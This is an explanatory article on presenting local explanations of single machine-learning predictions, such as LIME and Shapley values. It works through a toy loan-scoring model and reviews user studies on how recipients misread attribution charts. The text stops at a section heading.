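# Presenting explanations of single AI predictions in forms that help the people who receive them

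## Local explanations and how they are usually displayed

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave one output for one input, such as why a bank's model rejected a loan application or a hospital's model flagged a scan. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all its inputs. The recipient of a local explanation may be a loan applicant, a doctor or an auditor, and may know nothing about machine learning.

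A model here is a function that takes a list of numbers or categories and returns a number. Software has usually set its internal parameters by fitting them to past data. Each item on the list is a feature, such as an applicant's income, a word in a message or a patch of an image. The returned number is called the prediction, even when it does not concern the future. For a model that sorts inputs into classes, it is the score or probability of one class. Anyone can read a function with three or four terms, but deep neural networks have far too many parameters for that, and having the code does not help much, as Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. Researchers have therefore built procedures that probe a model from outside by feeding it altered inputs and summarising the outputs.

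Most of these procedures produce a feature attribution, a number for each feature that measures its share in, or influence on, one prediction. Two are very widely used: LIME, which fits a small substitute model around the input, and Shapley values, which divide the difference between two predictions among the features. Their output looks much the same on a screen, a list of features with a signed number beside each, but the numbers mean different things, as a toy model can illustrate.

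### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula, invented for the purpose, and approves anyone who reaches 50:

score = 45 + min(income, 40) − 0.5 × debt − penalty

Income and debt are in thousands. Each thousand of income up to 40 adds one point, and income above that adds nothing. Each thousand of debt subtracts half a point. Each late payment subtracts 5 points if debt is at most 40 and 10 points if it is above 40. Statisticians call this dependence of the late-payment penalty on debt an interaction, and it is the only part of this model that makes attribution less than obvious.

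The applicant has an income of 42, a debt of 50 and 2 late payments. Her score is 45 + 40 − 25 − 20 = 40, and the lender refuses her. A reference applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 30 and 1 late payment scores 45 + 30 − 15 − 5 = 55, which is 15 points higher, and gets the loan.

A mixed applicant takes each feature's value from either the refused applicant or the reference, so three features give eight mixed applicants. Either method needs only their scores here.

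| Values taken from the refused applicant | Income, debt, late payments | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30, 30, 1 | 55 |
| income | 42, 30, 1 | 65 |
| debt | 30, 50, 1 | 40 |
| late payments | 30, 30, 2 | 50 |
| income and debt | 42, 50, 1 | 50 |
| income and late payments | 42, 30, 2 | 60 |
| debt and late payments | 30, 50, 2 | 30 |
| all three | 42, 50, 2 | 40 |

### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

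*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to run the model, not examine its internals. A function too complicated to describe as a whole may be close to a straight line near one input, so LIME fits a line there. This line is a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one near that input. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the many later variants, divides the procedure into four steps.

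The procedure begins by defining features that a person can interpret. For a text, these are the words, each present or absent. For an image, they are superpixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. For a table, the standard software divides each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles, and each feature is a yes-or-no statement such as "debt is between 35 and 60". The input is then represented as a string of ones, $x'$, because all of its own words, patches or ranges are present.

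Next, LIME makes altered copies by switching some of the ones to zeros. For each zero, it deletes the word, greys out the image patch, or moves the number to another bin. It then runs the original model on each copy. According to LIME's documentation, the software by default makes 5,000 copies for a table row and 1,000 for an image. For tables, it samples each column separately, so columns that are correlated in the real data are not correlated in the samples, and some copies may describe people who are very unlikely to exist.

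The third step fits the surrogate, which has the form $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_j w_j z'_j$. Copies that resemble the original should count for more, and LIME gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original. This weighting function is the proximity kernel:

$$\pi_x(z') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x',z')^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls off. LIME then looks for the coefficients $w_j$ that minimise the weighted squared difference between the model $f$ and the surrogate $g$:

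$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z')\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $z'$ is the string of ones and zeros for an altered copy, and $z$ is the same copy in the form the model receives. Ribeiro and colleagues add a penalty for complexity, in practice a cap on the number of features, because a recipient cannot take in hundreds of weights. Finally, the software shows the coefficients, largest first.

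The loan model is small enough to fit the explanation by hand. Each input is coded 1 if it has the refused applicant's value and 0 if it has the reference applicant's. The table above already lists every possible copy, so no random sampling is needed. Setting $\sigma$ to about 1.2 halves the weight with each value replaced, giving 1 for the applicant herself and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 for copies with one, two and three values replaced. Weighted least squares then gives a constant of 57.2 and coefficients of +10 for income, −18.3 for debt and −8.3 for late payments. These add up to 40.6 rather than the true score of 40 because a linear model cannot exactly reproduce the interaction between debt and late payments.

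That gap is a small failure of fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models trained to use at most ten features for any input, and it recovered more than 90% of the features that mattered. Garreau and von Luxburg later analysed the default version of LIME for tables mathematically. They found that for linear models, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own, and features the model ignores get zero, apart from sampling noise. For models built from decision trees, they found artefacts that could mislead. In their experiments, changing the kernel width could change a coefficient's sign, and in one case going from four bins to five pushed every coefficient of a linear model close to zero. Knab and colleagues still list instability among LIME's open problems, since two runs on the same input can give noticeably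 different weights.

The bins also change what a coefficient means. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) explain in *bLIMEy* that, for a value between 2 and 7, the coefficient compares being inside that range with being outside it. Two applicants who fall into the same bins on every column therefore get the same explanation, apart from noise, even if their scores differ. Other software doesn't use bins and fits the line to the raw numbers, so the coefficient is an ordinary slope, such as the change in score per thousand of debt.

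### Shapley values: shares that add up

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players in a cooperative game according to their contributions. When the method is applied to a prediction, the players are the features and the payoff is the difference between the actual prediction and a reference prediction. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an intuitive description of the calculation. The features are added one at a time in a random order, and each one changes the prediction by some amount. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

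In the loan model, bringing in a feature means replacing the reference applicant's value with the refused applicant's. Income raises the score by 10 no matter when it is brought in, because 40 points replace 30 and nothing else in the formula depends on income, so its share is +10.

Debt interacts with late payments, so its movement depends on which of the two comes first. If debt comes first, it lowers the score by 10 points directly. It also pushes the applicant over the threshold of 40, which doubles the penalty on the single late payment in the reference and lowers the score by 5 more, for a movement of −15. If the late payments come first, there are two of them to double, and debt's movement is −20. Each case covers half of the orders, so debt's share is −17.5. The late payments lower the score by 5 points if they come before debt and by 10 if they come after it, so their share is −7.5.

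The general formula does the same averaging without listing the orders. Write $v(S)$ for the prediction when the features in the set $S$ take the applicant's values and the others take the reference values. With $n$ features in the full set $N$, the share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. For three features it takes the values 2/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 2/6, and for debt the sum runs

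$$\tfrac{2}{6}(40-55) + \tfrac{1}{6}(50-65) + \tfrac{1}{6}(30-50) + \tfrac{2}{6}(40-60) = -17.5$$

where every number in the brackets comes from the table of mixed applicants.

The three shares add up to the whole difference between the two applicants' predictions: 55 + 10 − 17.5 − 7.5 = 40. This property, which different authors call additivity, efficiency or local accuracy, holds for any model, however complex. *The Explanation Game* (2019) writes it as $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i$, where $\phi_0$ is the reference prediction. LIME's surrogate is not guaranteed to have this property, which is why its coefficients gave 40.6 instead of 40.

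The two methods are still closely related. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that a weighted regression like LIME's returns exactly the Shapley values if a particular set of weights replaces the proximity kernel. In the three-feature case, those weights are equal for the six mixed applicants and infinite for the two pure ones, so the fitted line must pass through 55 and 40. Refitting the loan model this way changes the coefficient of debt from −18.3 to −17.5 and that of late payments from −8.3 to −7.5. Lundberg and Lee called their framework SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and most practitioners now encounter Shapley values through the software of the same name. The regression is useful in practice because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, so exact calculation soon becomes too slow.

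### A share is different from a slope

A slope describes what happens when a feature moves a little from where it is. A share describes what has already happened on the way from the reference to the actual case. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the relation between the two:

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$$

The share is the slope $w_j$ multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, so a feature with a steep slope can still have a share of zero. In an example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), a person of exactly average height and weight gets a share of zero for both, although the model uses both. In the loan model, an applicant with the reference applicant's debt of 30 would get a debt share of zero, but each further thousand she borrowed would still lower her score by half a point. Christoph Molnar's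 textbook chapter *Shapley Values* warns that a positive share does not mean that raising the feature would raise the prediction.

Shares also depend on the reference, which can be chosen in more than one way. The loan example uses a single reference applicant, a variant that Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. SHAP more commonly starts from the model's average prediction over a set of data. Molnar's chapter shows how much this choice can change an explanation, using a model that predicts the sex of penguins. When one male bird was compared with all the penguins in the data, its bill length counted towards "female" more than any other feature did. When it was compared only with birds of its own species, its body weight explained the low probability of "female".

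Some versions fill in the missing features with values that are likely given the known ones. Sundararajan and Najmi object that this can assign a share to a feature the model never uses, because it correlates with one that the model does use. Their diabetes model ignored seven of its ten features, and all seven received non-zero shares. An auditor checking whether a lender's model ignores a protected attribute could wrongly conclude from such shares that the model uses it. The single-reference version avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the reference. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely offers a neutral reference, and that switching between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions. It therefore seems safest to read a set of shares as explaining one particular comparison. The loan shares explain why this applicant scored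 40 when another particular applicant scored 55, and a different comparison would yield different shares.

### How the numbers reach the recipient

For tabular data, explanations are usually displayed as a list or a horizontal bar chart. LIME puts one bin on each row, with a green bar for a positive influence and a red bar for a negative one. It sorts the rows by the size of the weight and shows at most ten by default. SHAP's charts, including the waterfall and force plots, start from the reference prediction and lay the shares end to end until they reach the actual one. SHAP uses red for shares that push the output up and blue for those that push it down. A red bar on a loan score can therefore mean that something lowered the score or raised it, depending on the package, and a recipient who has seen only one package's charts has no way to know this.

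For text, the software colours the words themselves. Ribeiro and colleagues showed a bar chart of the most influential words next to the document, with the same words highlighted in the text. Their example classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on test data. The highlighted words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with religion, so a reader could tell from a single document that the classifier was relying on words from the message format. The text display in SHAP's documentation colours each token (a word or part of one) and shows its exact value when the reader clicks on it.

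For images there are two common forms. LIME leaves the most influential superpixels visible, five of them by default, and can turn the rest of the picture grey. The alternative is a heat map with a value for every pixel. A heat map of this kind, like a coloured text, is a saliency map: an image or text coloured by how much each part mattered to the prediction. One way to get the pixel values is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and Najmi describe as a continuous cousin of the Shapley value. It moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ (now a reference image instead of a string of ones) to the actual image $x$, and adds up how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel along the way:

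$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

These values also add up to the difference between the two predictions. The method requires a model with gradients, so it works on neural networks but not on tree ensembles.

The best-known picture of this sort comes from a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues spoiled on purpose. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When it took a husky for a wolf, LIME's display left little but the snowy background visible. They showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. That is a large change for such a simple display. But the students had all taken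 a graduate course in machine learning and knew what a spurious correlation was, and the flaw was of a kind that shows up well as a region of a picture. A loan applicant brings no such training to her refusal, and gets something much plainer to look at. Starting from the reference score of 55 and ending at 40, with the largest share first, her explanation reads:

| Feature | Her value | Share of the difference |
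|---|---|---|
| Debt | 50 | −17.5 |
| Income | 42 | +10 |
| Late payments | 2 | −7.5 |

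## What recipients ask and what a coefficient list or heat map cannot tell them

The three numbers the refused applicant received are correct, but they may have little to do with what she wants to know. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most work in the field relied on researchers' own intuition of a good explanation, and argued that the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge what a layperson can use. Designers can do better by studying how people explain things to one another and by asking recipients what they want to know.

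### How people explain things to one another

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to study how people explain particular events in everyday life. His main finding is that these explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil, and the foil determines which features belong in the answer. In his example, a program sorts pictures of arthropods, and a user asks why it labelled one as a spider instead of a beetle. A good answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. The lack of a stinger is irrelevant because beetles have none either, but it would be worth mentioning if the user had asked about a bee.

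Some of the evidence for this comes from an experiment that Miller describes. Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked the eyes of people who watched two balls collide and judged what would have happened without the collision. The participants' eyes followed the path that one of the balls would have taken.

Everyday explanations are also selective. An event may have endless causes, but the listener expects to hear one or two. Explanations are social too, because the explainer fits them to what the listener seems to believe already, and the listener can ask further questions. Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities, which counts against the common habit of explaining a prediction with only a confidence score.

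According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the philosopher Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks older theories can handle the ones that are. A designer doesn't need to settle this, because many recipients do have a foil in mind. The applicant plainly has one, since she asked for a loan and the lender refused it.

By this standard her list is a decent start. It is short, and it is contrastive, because Shapley shares compare her with a reference applicant who scored 55. But the lender chose that comparison, and she wants to know why she fell short of approval, which takes only 50 points.

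### The question bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, approached the problem from the other end (this is Sarah Miller, a different researcher). They listed the kinds of explanation that existing software could produce, worked out which questions each kind could answer, and added questions about a model's data, output and performance. The result was a question bank with nine categories. Applied to the loan, they look like this:

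| Category | An example from the loan case |
|---|---|
| Input | What data did the lender build the model from? |
| Output | What does a score of 40 mean, and what does the lender do with it? |
| Performance | How often do approved applicants fail to repay? |
| How | How does the model score applicants in general? |
| Why | Why did this applicant score 40? |
| Why not | Why did she not get the loan? |
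| What if | What would she score if she earned more? |
| How to be that | What would she have to change to get the loan? |
| How to still be this | How much more could an approved applicant borrow and stay approved? |

Their mapping lists feature attributions for a single prediction, including saliency maps, beside only one of the nine, "Why". They then took the bank to 20 designers of AI products at IBM and asked what users of those products wanted to know. One designer had tried LIME on a model that predicted clothing sales. It could show that a pair of trousers would sell badly because of its boot cut, but she could not use the list of weights to answer her next question, "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

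The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. The rest included questions about how the system changes over time, what its terms mean, and how other people had fared with it. Designers often ranked "Why" and "Why not" at the top, and said that users asked them mostly after a surprising result. Only three of the 170 questions belonged to the last three categories in the table, which concern changed inputs. This counts against the claim that recipients mainly want to know what would change the outcome. However, Liao and colleagues suggest that people seldom ask for a kind of explanation they have never seen, and their interviewees thought such features would be useful once they had considered them. The interviewees were also designers speaking for their users, mostly about tools for analysis and decision support, and someone a lender has just turned down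 is in a different position from those users.

A person's role may be the best predictor of what they ask. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people around a model by their goals. A customer wants to understand or contest a decision, a banker wants to use the model's output in making one, and an auditor wants to assess fairness, robustness and compliance. In the loan case, the applicant asks what she can change and whether the lender has her record right. The loan officer asks how close she came to approval and whether to overrule the refusal. The auditor asks whether the lender treats similar people alike and whether the explanation matches the model. Dhar and colleagues recommend surrogate methods, in which they include both LIME and SHAP, for developers and auditors, and counterfactual explanations for customers and bankers. A counterfactual explanation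 is a changed version of the input for which the model gives a different outcome. These recommendations are their own judgement from the literature, illustrated with an imagined case.

Even when the type of recipient is known, one question can mean several things. "Why did you refuse me?" may be a request for a remedy or the start of a complaint. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes an interview procedure for finding out which is meant, and reports trying it with nine doctors and research nurses during the design of a system to predict adverse events in healthcare. The interviewer first explains what task the AI will do, then asks what questions it would have to answer to be useful, effective and trustworthy. For each question, the interviewer asks why the person would raise it and what a good answer would look like. These follow-ups matter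 most, because they distinguish people who use the same words for different needs.

### What the three numbers leave out

An explanation's scope is the set of questions that someone could answer correctly using only what the explanation shows. The applicant's list has a narrower scope than it seems to, and the loan formula is simple enough to show where that scope ends.

Income is the one feature in her favour. More income would not raise her score, although a share of +10 may suggest that it would. Income above 40 doesn't count in the formula, and she already earns 42, so she would still score 40 if she earned 60 or 600. The share shows only that she is better placed than someone who earns 30. LIME's coefficient for income is also +10 and compares the same two values. Neither number shows how her score would change if her income rose or fell from its current level.

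With debt, even knowing the response to a small change would mislead her. She needs 10 more points and can get them by paying off 10 thousand, but at her present debt each thousand gains only half a point, so by that slope she would have to pay off 20. Paying off 10 gains 5 points along the slope and brings her debt down to 40. At that level, each of her two late payments takes off 5 points instead of 10, which gains her another 10. Her score rises to 55 and she gets the loan. If she stops at 9, she scores 44.5 and the lender refuses her again. Neither a slope measured at a debt of 50 nor a share shows the threshold at 40. Her list, which runs from 55 down to 40, also doesn't mark the threshold that matters most to her, the pass mark of 50.

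The jump happens because debt and late payments interact. For the reference applicant, the higher debt alone takes off 15 points and one more late payment alone takes off 5, but the two together take off 25. The Shapley formula adds half of the extra 5 points to each feature's share, so nobody can tell from the list that the two interact.

Late payments have the smallest share, so her explanation lists them last, yet a change in them alone can reverse the decision. With one late payment instead of two, she would score exactly 50. Someone who read −7.5 as the number of points she could regain would have expected 47.5 and another refusal. She cannot undo a late payment she really made, but if the lender recorded one by mistake, that error caused the refusal.

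The order of the rows also depends on the reference applicant, whom the list does not describe. Suppose she compares herself with a neighbour who got the loan with an income of 60, the same debt of 50 and no late payments. The neighbour scores 60. Relative to him, her late payments have a share of −20, while debt and income have shares of zero. Her file and the model have not changed, but the feature that came last now explains the whole difference between their scores. This is arguably the better explanation for her, because she chose the comparison.

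The loan example shows no run-to-run variation because the earlier fit used every possible copy of the input instead of a random sample. Suppose a run drew only four copies, the applicant herself and the three that replace one of her values. The fitted line would pass through all four, with coefficients of −20 for debt and −10 for late payments. A run that drew the reference applicant and the three copies that keep one of her values would give −15 and −5. Real software draws thousands of copies, which is enough to give stable coefficients with three features. With 30 features, however, there are about a billion possible copies, and 5,000 is a small sample of them. The recipient sees one set of coefficients and no indication of how much they might change in another run. Knab and colleagues point out that even a person who notices the variation cannot tell whether it comes from the explanation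 method or from the model.

The model may also change, since lenders retrain their models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A computer has checked the proof, which assumes only the Rashomon property. That term usually means that several different models fit the same data about equally well.

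The display also doesn't show how closely the explanation matches the model, and even a small mismatch can matter. The LIME surrogate fitted earlier missed the applicant's own score by only 0.6 points. But if she had one late payment, it would give her 48.9, while the model would give her 50. An officer who relied on the surrogate would wrongly tell her that correcting the record won't help. Shapley shares add up exactly to the difference between her score and the reference applicant's, but that doesn't guarantee they match the model for anyone in between.

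Finally, the list does not show which other applicants it applies to. Another applicant, with an income of 35, a debt of 35 and 2 late payments, scores 52.5 and gets the loan. For her, each further thousand of income up to 40 adds a point, and each late payment takes off 5 points, not 10. An officer who had learnt from the first case that income makes no difference would give her bad advice. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) recommends publishing a sheet with every explanation method that states how far the method's results generalise and what it assumes, for instance that the features are independent. It also recommends a warning that most explanations are not causal. An explanation of the loan formula can show what would raise the applicant's score, but not whether paying off debt would make her more likely to repay the next loan.

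Heat maps have the same gaps, and recipients are less likely to notice them. In the husky photograph from the earlier experiment, LIME's display left the snow visible, so a viewer would naturally conclude that the snow caused the error. The display does not show what the classifier would have predicted if the dog had stood on grass, or whether it would also have labeled snow with no animal in it a wolf. To find out, someone has to edit the photograph and run the classifier again.

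### Three lenders with the same explanation

Some questions can't be answered from the numbers, however carefully the recipient reads them. Suppose three lenders use formulas that differ only in the points they give for income. The first is the original, which adds one point per thousand up to 40 thousand and then stops. The second gives everyone 5 points and adds five-sixths of a point per thousand without limit. The third gives the same points as the others at an income of 30 thousand, rises by 1.2 points per thousand up to 40 thousand, and then falls by one point per thousand.

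All three lenders give 30 points for an income of 30 and 40 points for an income of 42, so they give the same scores to the applicant and the reference applicant, and the same three shares. If her income then rises to 54, the first lender still scores her at 40, the second scores her at 50 and approves the loan, and the third scores her at 28. She therefore cannot tell from a share of +10 whether a raise would help, hurt or do nothing.

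*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. "Complete" is the paper's word for additive, measured from a baseline (the reference data). "Linear" here means that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

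They treat the reader of an explanation as someone testing a hypothesis. She wants to know, for example, whether raising a feature near its present value would raise the prediction or lower it. She may use any rule she likes to decide, as long as it looks only at the attributions. The rule's specificity is the chance it is guaranteed to have of being right when the first hypothesis is true, whatever the rest of the model looks like, and its sensitivity is the corresponding guarantee when the second is true. The theorem states that

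$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule is guaranteed to recognise 80% of one kind, it can be guaranteed to recognise at most 20% of the other. Tossing a suitably weighted coin, without using the explanation, does equally well. The proof generalises the example of the three lenders. For any behaviour near the case and any attribution, Bilodeau and colleagues construct a model that has both by changing the model away from the case until the total is right.

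The theorem has conditions, and they matter in practice:

- The feature must vary over a continuous range around the case (a sufficiently long list of discrete values would also do), and some of the baseline must lie outside the range that the question is about. One training example outside it is enough.
- The family of possible models must be rich enough to bend. Moderately sized neural networks are. Linear models are not, and most attribution methods do identify how a linear model behaves.
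- The reader must know nothing else about the model. If the lender tells her that more income never lowers a score, she can rule out the third lender at once.

The theorem's guarantee is also only for the worst case, so attributions might still usually point the right way. For one very simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and compared the attributions of 20 test cases with how the networks behaved when a feature moved by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Plain gradients and LIME, which describe the neighbourhood of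 the case and do not depend on a distant baseline, could do better on simple tabular data. On images, where the features were single pixels, every method was about as good as chance.

The test made small changes to one feature at a time, but a person looking at a picture attends to regions rather than single pixels, so the image result may overstate the problem with heat maps. For a table of loan features, however, the test is close to what an applicant wants to know. As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what the question is, then running the model on changed inputs and looking at the outputs, as the worked examples above did.

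### How people fill the gaps

A narrow scope would do little harm if recipients noticed where it ended, but they rarely did in an interview study reported in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026). All nine participants had applied for a credit card before, and none had training in machine learning. They looked at the case of "Alex", who wanted a higher credit limit and had received a score of 31 from a neural network with six input features. In the first stage, they saw three explanations of that score one after another: a chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of response curves, which plot the prediction for one case as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. They had two minutes with each, then answered four questions using only that explanation, giving their reasoning aloud.

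No single explanation could answer all four questions. The table shows how many participants still drew an answer from an explanation that did not contain it.

| Question | SHAP chart | Counterfactual | Response curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact? | in scope | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Did the present value raise or lower the score? | in scope | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | in scope |
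| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 of 9 | in scope | in scope |

Participants generally found the answer when the explanation contained it. When it didn't, they seldom concluded that it was missing, and instead made an assumption about how the explanation worked that let them carry on. One participant reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and Alex should increase them. By the same reasoning, the applicant in the loan list should borrow more, because debt has a share of −17.5. She would reject that conclusion using common sense, but common sense wouldn't help her with a feature whose meaning she doesn't know. With the counterfactual, seven people assumed that the features Alex had to change were the ones that had mattered most. With the curves, all nine took the steepness or shape of a line as a measure of importance and expected Alex's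 curves to hold for other applicants.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, after the programmers' term "leaky abstraction", a simplification that works only for people who know what it hides. An explanation is leaky when it leaves out details of its construction that people need to read it correctly. People made different errors with different displays, which supports the view that the display is partly at fault.

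Nine interviews cannot establish how common these errors are, and the procedure may have encouraged them, since people who hear a question tend to assume it has an answer. Still, the table gives reason to doubt that replacing the bar chart would solve the problem, because the two alternatives attracted more unsupported answers than the SHAP chart did, although to different questions. One of the cells marked "in scope" is also doubtful. To find out how Alex could reach 50, participants added up the effects from several curves. Xuan and colleagues accept this as a sound reading, but it fails for the loan model. Cutting the applicant's debt to 30 gains 20 points and removing one late payment gains 10, but doing both gains only 25, because the two features interact. In the later stages of the study, showing all three explanations together did not reliably help either.

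*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, reports an earlier and larger experiment in which 200 people judged statements about a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. They did not have to choose between "true" and "false", because they could also answer "cannot infer from the explanation". The models were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right, so poor fidelity could not account for misreadings. Each person saw four kinds of explanation, each with one statement that the explanation settled and one that it did not. For example, one statement shown with a chart of feature importance claimed that a higher body-mass index and more insulin would increase the predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the chart showed how much each feature mattered to the model overall but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

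People understood feature importance charts and decision-surface plots (maps of the prediction as two features vary) better than counterfactuals or the model's own equation or tree. But they also read too much into the charts and plots more often, and those who did were more confident than those who saw the limits. Readers have little reason to wonder what an easy-to-follow explanation omits, so recipients' reports that an explanation was clear are a poor guide to whether they understood it.

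Technical training does not remove the problem. According to Xuan and colleagues, a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists widely misused interpretability tools, and Collaris and colleagues found that practitioners' expectations of local feature importance did not consistently match the assumptions behind the methods.

Readers can misjudge the one quantity that coloured text is meant to show, each word's importance score, even before the gaps in its scope matter. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), crowd workers rated how important each word had been, across several tasks, languages and ways of displaying the scores. Their ratings depended partly on word length, sentence length and how many such explanations they had already seen, none of which has anything to do with the score. Two corrections to the display compensated for word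 length and repeated exposure. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that the colouring of adjacent words also changes a word's apparent importance, and that left and right neighbours have different effects. They question whether designers should keep colouring text word by word.

### Matching the question to the form

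A designer who knows the recipient's question can look for a form of explanation that answers it. The mapping below uses the categories of Liao and colleagues where they apply and adds the properties they did not list. It also includes a form not yet introduced, the anchor, which is an if-then rule that almost always fixes the prediction, whatever the other features are. For example, in the loan model, anyone with a debt above 40 and two late payments fails, regardless of income.

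| Question | Property missing from the list | Answer in the loan case | Form that supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a higher income help? | Response to a change | No, she is past the cap of 40 | Response curve |
| What is the least debt I must pay off? | Thresholds | 10 | Counterfactual explanation, or a response curve with the pass mark drawn in |
| Do two of my problems make each other worse? | Interactions | Yes, a debt above 40 doubles the late-payment penalty | Chart of two features together |
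| Compared with whom? | Reference point | An applicant who scored 55 | Reference case shown beside the shares, or chosen by the recipient |
| Would the software give the same numbers again? | Run-to-run variation | Debt got −20 and −15 in two very small samples | Range over repeated runs |
| Do the numbers match the model? | Fidelity | LIME is 1.1 points too low for one late payment fewer | Error measured on nearby cases |
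| Does this hold for other applicants? | Validity for other cases | The refusal does, for a debt above 40 and two late payments | Anchor, with the share of cases it covers |

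## Choosing a chart for feature contributions

Explanation software usually offers several charts for the same attributions. Bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots would all show the refused applicant the three shares she already has. A response curve would instead show how her score changes as one feature varies.

### Four charts of one refusal

A bar chart needs only the shares. The designer draws a vertical line at zero and gives each feature a horizontal bar, with the longest at the top. The applicant's debt bar reaches 17.5 points to the left, her income bar 10 to the right and her late-payments bar 7.5 to the left. Because all three start from the same line, she can easily compare their lengths. The chart shows which features counted for and against her, compared with the reference applicant. The scores of 55 and 40 appear only if the designer prints them.

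A waterfall plot lays the same bars end to end along an axis of scores. SHAP's version starts at the bottom with the reference prediction and adds the smallest share first. The applicant's plot starts at 55, moves left to 47.5 for late payments, right to 57.5 for income, and left again to 40 for debt. It shows how the shares add up to the gap between the two scores, which an auditor may want to check.

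The corners between the bars are easy to misread because they need not match any score the model would give. Each bar shows a feature's effect averaged over all the orders in which features can be added. The first corner is at 47.5, but someone with the applicant's late payments and the reference applicant's income and debt would score 50 and get the loan.

A force plot serves the same purpose as a waterfall plot but takes less space, because it puts all the shares in one horizontal strip. Positive shares lie on the left and point right, negative shares lie on the right and point left, and they meet at the prediction, which is 40 for the applicant. Income fills the strip from 30 to 40, debt from 40 to 57.5, and late payments from 57.5 to 65. The reference score of 55 is a small mark inside the debt segment. To see how the shares add up, she has to subtract the 10 points on the left from the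 25 on the right and notice that the remaining 15 is the distance from 40 to 55.

To build a response curve, which some software calls a ceteris-paribus profile or an ICE curve, the designer has to run the model again on copies of the applicant's record, each with a different debt. The designer then plots the scores and marks the applicant's own position. Her score would be 75 with no debt and falls by half a point per thousand, reaching 55 at a debt of 40 thousand. Just above 40 thousand it drops by 10 points, then falls at the same rate as before, reaching her actual score of 40 at her actual debt of 50 thousand. If the designer also draws a line at the pass mark of 50, it crosses the curve at the drop, and the applicant can see that she has to reduce her debt to 40 thousand to pass.

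Her income curve rises by one point per thousand up to an income of 40 thousand, then stays flat. She is already on the flat part, which is below the pass mark. Late payments come in whole numbers, so they are better drawn as separate dots, at 60 for none, 50 for one and 40 for two. Each chart shows what she would score if only that feature were different.

Values spaced too far apart can distort the curve. If the designer ran the model only at every 20 thousand of debt and joined the dots, the drop would become a steady slope between 40 and 60 thousand, and the line would put her prediction at 45 instead of 40. The curve also holds only for her present values of the other features. The designer can show this by drawing another debt curve for a person with one late payment. That curve lies 5 points above hers up to a debt of 40 thousand and 10 points above it beyond that, so readers can see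 that debt and late payments interact.

### Bars do as well as waterfalls

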